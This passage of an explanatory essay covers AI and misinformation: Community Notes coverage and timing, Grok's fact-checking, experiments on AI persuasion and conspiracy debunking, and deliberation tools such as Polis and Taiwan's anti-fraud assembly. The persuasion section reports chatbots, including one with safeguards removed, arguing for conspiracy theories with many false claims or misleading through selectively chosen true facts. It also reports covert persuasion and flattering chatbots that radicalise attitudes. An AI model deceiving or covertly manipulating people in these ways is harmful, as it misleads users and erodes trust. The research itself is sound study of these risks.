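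NewsGuard looked for viral political falsehoods, so its figure is weak evidence about false posts in general. But earlier samples also show large gaps in coverage. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 74% of 283 misleading posts about the US elections displayed no accurate note (Fortune, 2024). In Europe that year, Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* found that X had taken no visible action on 68.8% of posts that professional fact-checkers had flagged. These studies chose their posts differently, so they can't show that coverage has got worse, but they suggest that a year of AI-written notes hasn't solved the problem for elections.

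Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 and now runs its own version of X's Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked, and found notes on only 3.0% of those on Instagram, against 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day as the old programme did, and that its notes are newer than X's. Meta could be labelling more posts overall while missing most of those AFP debunked, because volunteers choose different targets from professionals. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviewed 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms and found that about a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta's professional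 fact-checkers hadn't been allowed to flag, but many others offered opinions or unnecessary context.

Some of Instagram's gap may come from Meta's rules, which don't allow notes on ads, reels or stories. The three uncorrected Instagram posts that Mantzarlis gives as examples are all reels. The exclusion of ads is probably a bigger problem for fighting fraud, since scammers can buy ads.

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a note writer that watches for requests about US elections, searches for evidence and has several models check one another's drafts. DiResta still approves each note before submission. DiResta ran into two obstacles that make election claims hard to cover. First, every note needs a link to a source, but state and local government websites and social networks often block automated visitors. If a county clerk explains a suspicious video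 on Facebook, the bot can't read the explanation and has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. Second, raters can keep a well-sourced, neutrally worded note off the site when the subject is intensely partisan, as they had with Pratt.

Website owners could remove the first obstacle fairly easily. An election office or health department that publishes its corrections on a page open to bots would save every AI writer hours of waiting. The second is much harder to remove, because the requirement for agreement across parties is why many people trust the notes.

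Notes can also be wrong, and they can do damage before people finish rating them. Columbia Journalism Review describes an inaccurate note about a protest video on the news channel MSNBC. People shared a screenshot of the note before it had been fully rated and used it to accuse the channel of manipulation. Anybody who wants to discredit a true report could try the same thing.

### Asking Grok

Users who don't want to wait for the raters can ask Grok, which answers publicly in the thread, usually within seconds. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 of these exchanges from spring 2025 in *Asking Grok*. In about 18% of them, the user asked Grok to verify something. Grok usually replied before any Helpful note appeared on the same post, but few people other than the asker saw its replies.

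Fast answers help only if they are reliable. Bobek and colleagues cite a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand which found that Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time. Some of the disagreement may concern borderline cases, and newer versions may well do better. But even a better model will have trouble with a claim that is an hour old, because if it searches X for evidence that early, it will mostly find the rumour. When users asked about the Pratt screenshot early on, Grok called the result anomalous and said the data might be incomplete. It clearly rejected the claim only after other people had published corrections for it to find.

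### How much a late note prevents

A note doesn't help people who have already seen the post and moved on, so its effect depends on how much of the post's audience has yet to see it. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues, which found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another study, which found that notes roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

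If interest in a post halves every h hours and the note appears after t hours, 2^(−t/h) of all reposts are still to come, so the note averts 0.46 × 2^(−t/h) of the total. For an AI note, nine hours is a reasonable value for t, because a typical post takes about three hours to reach the largest feed and a typical note then takes six more to get a verdict.

| Note appears after | Reposts averted if interest halves every 90 minutes | Reposts averted if interest halves every 6 hours |
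|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 29% | 41% |
| 3 hours | 12% | 33% |
| 5 hours | 5% | 26% |
| 9 hours | 0.7% | 16% |

The table is based on the simplifying assumptions that interest declines smoothly from the moment of posting, that the note cuts all later reposts by the same 46%, and that writing the note takes no time. It also adds two medians from different sets of posts, which gives only a rough idea of the typical total. Very popular posts may get their notes sooner. ProPublica found a median of just over five hours for posts about the war between Israel and Hamas in November 2023, when humans wrote all the notes.

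Published data suggest that the 90-minute column is about right for an ordinary post. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), estimated that the median tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes. But an ordinary post rarely gets a note, because interest fades before ten people have rated one. Posts that do get notes tend to hold attention for longer. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) summarises a study of 237,180 fact-checked posts and their reposts, in which notes cut later spread by 61.2% and total engagement by an estimated 14.9%. If the two figures are comparable, about a quarter of the engagement came after the note. With a nine-hour delay, interest would then halve every four and a half hours, and the 46% effect would avert about 11% of all reposts. The same study found notes less effective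 on political posts and on posts from prominent accounts, which election rumours depend on.

The decline isn't always smooth, either. The Pratt rumour lasted for days as it moved from anonymous accounts to a polling company and then to the president. Each new post set off another round of sharing, so a note that came too late for the first post could still have been in time for the later ones.

The overall effect is much smaller because few false posts get a note. If a note averts 16% of a post's reposts but only 6.9% of false posts get one, as in the NewsGuard sample, notes avert about 1.1% of all reposts of false posts, assuming that posts with notes are as popular as the rest. Making every note appear instantly would raise this to 3.2%. Putting a note on every false post would raise it to 16%, even if the notes were still nine hours late. For partisan claims, then, X would avert more reposts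 by getting more notes through the rating process than by getting them written faster.

### Falsehoods that notes can catch

Notes work best on falsehoods that are repeated. X can recognise an image or video that already has a note and attach the note to the next post that uses it, which is why ProPublica found that some notes appeared almost instantly. The six hours of rating are needed only once, and every later copy is corrected from the start. This makes it easy to correct someone who recycles old war footage as news of an attack or keeps selling the same miracle cure. DiResta finds that notes work very well on scams, AI-generated images and out-of-context videos, where no political party has a stake in the lie.

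Many election rumours also recur. DiResta expects claims about dead voters, destroyed ballots and suspicious machines in every election. But the place and details change, so a note about an earlier rumour doesn't settle a new one, and someone with local knowledge has to find out what happened. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran a "Rumor Control" website, whose staff were in touch with election officials and had time to publish explanations. A health department could prepare similarly for the hoaxes that follow every outbreak by publishing the basic facts in advance and naming someone to answer questions about new claims within the hour.

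Without that preparation, a new rumour goes uncorrected for several hours. That is long enough for an attacker who wants people to flee a building or stay away from a hospital, because they will act before anyone has rated a note. Companies with direct control over an account can sometimes move faster. In the Pratt case, the prediction market Kalshi asked influencers it was paying to delete posts that cast doubt on the election, while raters had yet to agree on the notes. Elon Musk, X's owner, has also suggested messaging people who engaged with a post that later received a note. This would reach some of the people who saw the falsehood before the note appeared, but only if a note was eventually approved.

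Notes cannot correct claims made in private conversations. No outside rater could have seen the messages from the dating-app studio's invented people, for example, though notes might have helped against the studio's public advertising on a platform that allows notes on ads. A group that is building a bomb or growing a virus makes no public claim to correct. Notes become useful against such a group only after the attack, when people need to know which water is safe to drink and strangers online are giving conflicting answers.

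## Whether AI persuades people of truths more easily than of falsehoods

Unlike a note under a post, a chatbot can talk with people in private. It can ask someone why they think an outbreak is a hoax and respond to their reasons. But a propagandist or recruiter can instruct the same chatbot to argue the other way. When both sides have AI, whichever side holds more conversations will win unless AI persuades people of truths more easily than of falsehoods.

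In the Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Finnveden uses "asymmetric persuasion" to mean how capable AI is of persuading people of true things, compared with persuading them of anything at all. The natural test is to have one model argue for the truth with some people and for a falsehood with others. If it moves belief T points towards the truth in the first group and F points towards the falsehood in the second, on a 100-point scale, truth's advantage is T − F. A trial that only tests debunking measures T but not F. In 2024 Finnveden found the early evidence encouraging, because models in a "web of lies" test seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things. Later experiments have mostly failed to confirm this.

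### Conversations that reduce false beliefs

In the best-known debunking experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with an AI. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's checked claims true and none false.

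In June 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about the paper. It reports that screening rules were applied inconsistently and that a coding error added spurious rows to the public dataset. The basic finding still looks solid. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, released in September, show a reduction of about 20% among the 2,044 people in the main analyses. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

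*Just the facts* varied these conversations in an experiment with 1,297 people, and the debunking effect also persisted through most of the changes. The conversations seem to work by presenting relevant facts and evidence, which is a problem for new rumours because few facts are available yet.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether talking with a language model reduced conspiracy beliefs within days of two shootings. One experiment, with 472 participants, followed the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump. The other, with 1,042, followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants held conspiratorial views about the event. A conversation with the model reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared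 with reading a list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model argued less from evidence and more often urged people to wait for it.

It is less clear whether the conversations protect people against later rumours. Two months after the first experiment, people who had received the debunking were less likely to hold conspiratorial beliefs about a second attempt on Trump's life. But the Kirk debunking made no detectable difference to beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

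### The same models arguing for falsehoods

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that Finnveden's definition requires. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. A separate fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so when the chatbot argued against a theory, it was nearly always arguing for the truth.

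| Model | Average shift when arguing against the theory | Average shift when arguing for it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 points | 13.6 points | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 88.6% |
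| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it had no detectable advantage, on average, in arguing against a conspiracy theory over arguing for it. Among the newer models, Claude was more persuasive when promoting the conspiracy theory, while Gemini was more persuasive when arguing against it. Participants also rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger when it promoted the conspiracy theory, and said it gave them more new information.

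Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims gave truth an advantage of about 6 points, partly because in 15% of conversations the model never really argued for the conspiracy, and it often ended up arguing against it after setting out the facts. GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, did this without special instructions, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14 points when the researchers told it to promote the theory.

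The restriction didn't eliminate the effect, because a model can mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. Even in the most accurate quarter of the standard GPT-4o's conversations, belief in the conspiracy rose by 11.5 points. A fact-checker checking such a conversation sentence by sentence may find nothing to correct.

Truth had an advantage on some other measures. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the truth, while 7% moved that far towards the conspiracy. The researchers then told the misled group that the AI had deceived them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. The group's belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, to well below its starting level.

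The largest difference between debunking and promoting a conspiracy theory was in what people said they would post. In the study of newer models, participants drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the chat. Debunking reduced the proportion who would publish a post supporting the conspiracy by 24 percentage points. Promoting the conspiracy increased that proportion by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically clear. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe privately. However, participants only drafted the posts, so their reputations were not at risk.

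One weakness of these studies is that a conspiracy theory and its rebuttal differ in more than truth. The theory may also be more exciting, for example. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using questions on physics, logic and probability with two possible answers, one of them correct. In the first of its four experiments, 123 students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which always took the side opposite the student's on the last one. It won them over in 82% of cases when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the experiments, the AI was more persuasive when it was right only if people were already very confident in their answer.

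Finding out whether earlier advice had been right helped people most. With that feedback, they followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Feedback is rare in the cases that matter here. Someone convinced by a chatbot that an ethnic minority is plotting against them may never find out for certain whether it is true, and a fraud victim usually finds out after the money has gone.

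### Why persuasive models are less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion, and it deals with political opinions. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The study shows what makes a chatbot persuasive and how this affects its accuracy, but it doesn't measure T − F, because most of these opinions are not simply true or false.

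Instructing the chatbot to supply lots of facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. But a chatbot producing 25 facts in a few minutes gets more of them wrong. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of the chatbot's claims inaccurate.

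The inaccuracies look more like a by-product of the persuasion than its source. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. In the conspiracy studies, too, restricting GPT-4o to accurate claims left its debunking about as effective as before. A defender can therefore give up lying and lose little persuasiveness, provided there are enough true facts to use.

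The study also found that a small group doesn't need the best model. The researchers generated at least 12 replies at each turn and had a second model, trained on earlier conversations, pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group doesn't need a gifted speaker either, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI outperformed human experts, including elite debaters.

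### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in nearly all these experiments are paid to sit through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version argued against its users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally, which moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, close to the average of 0.45 that the paper cites for nine debunking trials.

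Four in ten users of the persuasive version never encountered the message, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for it. That explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on those who did encounter it was still just 0.068. A passing remark persuades much less than an argument. A debunking feature in an ordinary chatbot would have the same difficulty, since people rarely bring up the rumour it is meant to correct. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that elections or voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

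This is more reassuring about a company that secretly biases its assistant than about fraudsters or recruiters, who can choose the subject and keep talking for weeks. The operators of the fake dating apps, for instance, had no trouble keeping conversations going. Covert persuaders can also hide their intent. In a trial with 1,500 British participants, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, a loss that an honest health department would have to accept.

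Changing what somebody believes may also not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But its effects on attitudes didn't correlate with its effects on behaviour. A debunking conversation that reduces belief in a conspiracy by 12 points could therefore have almost no effect on whether anyone acts on it, and so could a conversation that increases belief.

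### People at risk of radicalisation

No published trial appears to have tested debunking chatbots on people whom extremists were recruiting. *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* reports the closest trial, which randomly assigned 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory to a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to a control condition. The conversation substantially reduced belief in the theory and made participants who had disliked Jews view them more favourably. This is encouraging because such beliefs are often part of a person's identity. But far more people hold antisemitic beliefs than prepare to attack a synagogue, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study.

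The experiment after the Kirk shooting also measured support for political violence, and the debunking had no effect on it. Support was already near the bottom of the scale, so there was little to reduce, and too few participants favoured violence to show whether a chatbot would dissuade people who do.

People who agree to talk with a debunking bot may also trust AI more than a typical recruit does. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI moved more easily in both directions. Distrust might also protect someone from a recruiter's chatbot, unless the chatbot pretends to be human. Blasiak (2026) points out in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* that people are hard to reach because radicalisation increasingly happens online and many of those affected never encounter prevention programmes.

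AI companies could reach some of them through their own products. ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, already directs chatbot users at risk of self-harm to crisis support for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reported in April that ThroughLine was exploring a similar service for violent extremism, with guidance from the Christchurch Call, an anti-extremism initiative. OECD's *New Zealand Develops AI Tool to Redirect Extremist Users to Deradicalization Support* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the tool is still in testing. It would offer support from both humans and a chatbot.

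Such a service would give companies an alternative to banning a worrying account or calling the police. Many more false alarms could also be acceptable, because an unnecessary offer of help does much less harm than an unnecessary police visit. But a clumsy intervention could confirm somebody's belief that the authorities are watching them. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, announce a benchmark for how chatbots handle these conversations. That benchmark should come before any wide release of the service.

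Jonathan Hall, the UK's reviewer of terrorism law, has warned that "terrorist chatbots" could become a new route to radicalisation, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. A second GNET essay examines several attacks from 2025 and 2026, including Tumbler Ridge, and argues that an ordinary chatbot can deepen a user's grievance and fixation with no extremist directing it. These cases can't show whether the attackers would have become violent anyway, but they suggest that a recruiter isn't always necessary.

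### How much truth's advantage is worth

In the experiments, truth had roughly no advantage on average when both sides could say anything. The advantage rose to about 6 points when the model had to be accurate. A company can require accuracy from the chatbots it runs, but not from a model that an attacker has downloaded and modified. An honest defender will therefore probably face an attacker who is free to lie.

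Suppose an attacker's chatbot talks to 10,000 undecided people and moves each of them 13.6 points towards a falsehood, as GPT-4o did without safeguards. An honest chatbot that moves people 11 points the other way would need about 12,400 conversations to cancel the effect on average belief. If the attacker also had to be accurate, 4,100 would be enough. If the honest chatbot talked to the people who were misled and moved each of them 19.2 points, as the corrections after the experiment did, it would need about 7,100. These figures come from separate studies and assume that all the effects last equally long, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on reach.

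Defenders have several ways to make up the difference against influence operations. The operators have to publish, so others can identify the falsehood and sometimes who is seeing it. They also need people to pass it on, and debunking reduces sharing far more than promotion increases it. Operators have also had trouble finding an audience. A health department facing an outbreak hoax could put a debunking chatbot on the page where people book vaccinations and reach many of those who are still undecided.

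Recruiters can work in private, and they need only a few people. Returning the average belief of thousands of people to where it started doesn't help if a handful have become willing to kill. People's reluctance to post falsehoods in public doesn't help either, because a recruit can keep quiet. For now, friends who hear about a plan and report it are a better-tested defence against recruitment than any chatbot.

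## Deliberating on countermeasures

Someone who reports a friend's plan for an attack will want to know what the police are allowed to do about it. Society also has to decide how alarming a chat must be before an AI company passes it on, and how long a bank may hold a payment that looks like fraud. Deliberation can produce rules and powers that people accept even if they would have chosen different ones, though it won't find an attacker. It is useful only if it settles these rules and powers before an attack.

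Software can help a large group reach agreement in two ways. Polis searches participants' statements for ones that every camp supports. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a new statement for the group and then revises it.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is the open-source system behind pol.is. Small and colleagues described its method in *Polis* (2021):

1. The organisers ask a question, and participants answer it in short statements.
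2. Participants see one another's statements one at a time and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can't reply, so they have little opportunity to quarrel.
3. The software puts the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then draws a map on which people who voted alike are close together.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into a few groups.
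5. For each statement, the software estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together.

Suppose 100 people vote on how to stop scam advertisements, and the software finds a group of 80 and a group of 20.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all investment advertisements | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
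| Make platforms repay victims if they ignored a warning | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

The ban is more popular, but repayment scores five times as high because both groups like it. (The real calculation includes a small correction that makes it harder for a statement with few votes to top the list.) As in Community Notes, approval from both groups counts for more than a large majority in one. This gives a small group something close to a veto, which fake participants could exploit.

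*Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) classifies Polis as "aggregative", in contrast to tools that map the arguments for and against a proposal. Polis is very good at showing where people already agree, but it gives participants less chance to change one another's minds because they only vote on statements.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

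The Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from reasoned exchange among free and equal people. It works with small groups:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
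4. The system runs an election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the winner.
5. Members write criticisms of the winning statement.
6. The language model writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the system ranks and selects again.

The election can choose a draft that hardly anyone likes best. If two of five members prefer A to B to C, two prefer C to B to A, and one likes B best, then B beats either rival head-to-head by three votes to two. B is acceptable to everyone, which is roughly what a group statement should be.

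Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 participants in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). In the main comparison with humans, British participants met in groups of six, and one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and wrote a statement for the other five. The five preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points during deliberation. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting criticisms without overriding the majority's position. The team got similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. This replication is useful, but one by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

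A 56% preference over an amateur mediator is a modest win, and it doesn't show that the system can match a professional. But the system can serve thousands of groups at once, which no professional can. The participants were also discussing ordinary political questions, with no emergency and nobody trying to sabotage the result.

Some supporters of AI in deliberation are wary of letting it write the consensus. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have made from AI that generates the agreed statement, which they think risks replacing the deliberation it is meant to help. Polis takes the first, safer approach, while the Habermas Machine takes the second, although its participants can criticise the result.

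### Taiwan's online assembly

Taiwan has the best-documented case of a government using deliberation against a kind of small-group misuse. Criminals were impersonating famous people, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, in social media advertisements for fake investments. A legislator citing police data said that scam cases of all kinds rose from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023 (Taipei Times, 2024). Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, attributed the increase to generative AI, which lets one person impersonate more than 100 people at a time.

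On 23 March 2024 Tang's ministry held an online assembly. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of 0.9%. The organisers selected people from these to match the population by age, sex and region, and 447 attended, in 44 groups of about ten. Tang has called them "statistically the same as the wider polity", which is roughly true of the traits the organisers matched. But 88% had a college education, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, though the organisers had aimed for about half. The assembly therefore included few people who are less comfortable online and perhaps easier to defraud.

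AI had a limited role in the discussion. The platform, which Stanford University developed, timed the speakers, set their order, nudged quiet members to speak and produced transcripts. Tang describes the rule as "AI only facilitates", meaning that an idea went forward only if its author convinced the nine other people at the table. Tang says that after five hours a language model merged the groups' ideas into one package, that more than 85% of participants were happy with it, and that the rest said they could live with it.

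The ministry's published results are for separate proposals, and they complicate this account.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Impose substantial fines on large platforms whose use of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until they have been reviewed and corrected | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
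| Have platforms detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% |
| Make platforms disclose their content algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Participants overwhelmingly wanted tough rules before they had discussed anything, and support for most proposals then fell slightly. So the assembly did not create the consensus, at least on these points. The most useful finding may be in the last row, where algorithm disclosure lost a third of its supporters in an afternoon. A government relying on an ordinary poll would have thought disclosure was about as politically safe as fines. Trust in the ministry rose by about 9 points, to 68%. These are before-and-after figures, so they can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing booklet or the session with experts.

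### From the assembly to the law

The assembly's agenda also went beyond scam advertisements. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists four topics, starting with whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. The ideas Tang recalls include making platforms liable for victims' full losses and slowing connections to the platforms' videos without censoring them.

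The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act contains recognisable versions of both. According to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a law firm's guide, the largest platforms must verify who places and pays for each advertisement, ensure that advertisements disclose any AI-generated likeness of a person, and remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning of it. A platform that fails to act can owe victims compensation jointly with the scammer. Fines run from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $7,000 to $345,000), and the government can restrict a platform's traffic for serious violations. The liability is narrower than the assembly's idea as Tang tells it, because a platform that meets its duties doesn't have to pay.

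Expert advisers met on 6 February, 46 days before the assembly, to help prepare for it. The ministry discussed the assembly's results with large technology companies on 17 April; its *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly* records that Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part. On 9 May, 47 days after the assembly, the Cabinet approved a draft law, according to the Ministry of Justice. The legislature passed it on 12 July, 111 days after the assembly (Chung 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). Tang has said that the law came "only two months" after the assembly, but two months is closer to the time the bill spent in the legislature.

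Enforcement took longer. The act took effect on 31 July, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024), but the duty to verify and disclose advertisers' identities began only in January 2025. Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (2025) reported the first fine on 22 May 2025, 14 months after the assembly, for two Facebook advertisements.

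### What reduced the scam advertisements

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports that the number of high-risk investment advertisements found by its scans fell by more than 99%, from 77,484 in the worst week of 2024 to about 388 a week in June 2026. Advertisements impersonating people or organisations fell by 98%, from 38,139 to about 670.

Comparing the worst week of one year with an average week of another exaggerates a decline, though hardly enough to explain one this large. A bigger problem is that the scans count only what the ministry's software recognises, and scammers have a strong incentive to learn how to avoid it. In June 2025 a legislator still described Facebook as "rife with fraud", according to the Taipei Times (2025). Between September 2024 and July 2026, officials also confirmed 542,082 scam reports made through the ministry's website, about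 25,000 a month. These include scam messages as well as advertisements, but they make it hard to accept Tang's description of the deepfake problem as "all but solved".

Fraud itself fell much less than the advertisements did. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) cites figures from the government's anti-fraud centre: investment fraud fell from an average of 186 cases a day in December 2024 to 90 in March 2025. That is a 52% drop, not the 48% in the title. Other scams fell by 20%, from 314 a day to 250. The advertising rules mostly affect investment fraud and the identity checks began in January, so this difference is what one would expect if the rules worked. But the government was running other anti-fraud campaigns at the same time, and three months is a short period.

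The most direct explanation for the fall in advertisements is enforcement by the platforms. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, an average of nearly 400,000 a month. Scammers evidently kept submitting advertisements, and Meta blocked many of them. The law gave platforms a strong reason to do this, since they could owe compensation if they ignored a warning.

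It is much less clear how much credit the assembly deserves, because many of the measures predated it. By October 2023 platforms already had to remove fraudulent investment advertisements within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 for each violation (Taipei Times, 2023). Google had restricted financial advertising in Taiwan to licensed firms since 2022 (Tainan City Government, 2024). Two weeks before the assembly met, Tang was urging legislators to pass changes to the electronic signature law that would make impersonation harder. By then the economics ministry had agreed to hand regulation of advertising platforms to Tang's ministry.

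The ministry's own report says only that the assembly's opinions "correspond to" the Cabinet's draft. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) noted that the bills passed quickly and "without much debate", and took this as a sign of consensus and public frustration with fraud. Taiwan would probably have passed a similar law without the assembly, though perhaps later or with weaker liability. Tang says the results showed legislators of every party that the package left nobody very unhappy, which could have made it safer to vote for. Nobody has measured that effect, which would require comparing Taiwan with a similar country that passed such a law without an assembly.

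### Larger deliberations and what summaries leave out

Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, because facilitators, venues and payments are expensive. A language model can summarise thousands of comments with almost no increase in the cost per comment. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the future of their area, casting more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise the results. The average participant voted on only about 3% of the ideas, so everyone depended on software to find out what the rest of the town thought.

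AI summaries can misrepresent public comments in ways that readers won't notice. Enríquez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues which found that AI summaries systematically under-represent minority views and change depending on the order in which the model reads the comments. These are serious faults in a debate about security, where the most valuable comment may come from a single laboratory technician who has spotted a way round the proposed rule.

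*AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, suggests also using AI to find arguments that appear in only one or two comments. Officials would then read a list of these alongside a summary of the common views. They can also check the summary by hand with little work. A random sample of 60 comments has a 95% chance of including any given view that 5% of the comments express, and a sample of 300 does the same for a view that 1% express. If a view appears in the sample but not in the summary, the summary needs correcting. But a point that only one person makes will almost certainly not appear in either sample, so the search for unusual comments is still necessary.

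Experiments on other parts of the process are fairly encouraging. Enríquez and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which a chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position, without adding any information. Their positions became less extreme, and they felt no loss of control over their opinions. In another 2025 trial, software that recommended comments to read increased participation. In other research, however, flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme while seeming unbiased to them, so people may enjoy using a bad facilitator.

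Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should support deliberation on a large scale. They accept that individual tools have succeeded in careful trials but that nobody has yet shown they work dependably in everyday use. They ask for standard tests of deliberative quality and of whether people keep control of their own conclusions. Until those tests exist, a government that buys such a system can judge it by little except participants' satisfaction, which Enríquez and colleagues warn can conflict with quality.

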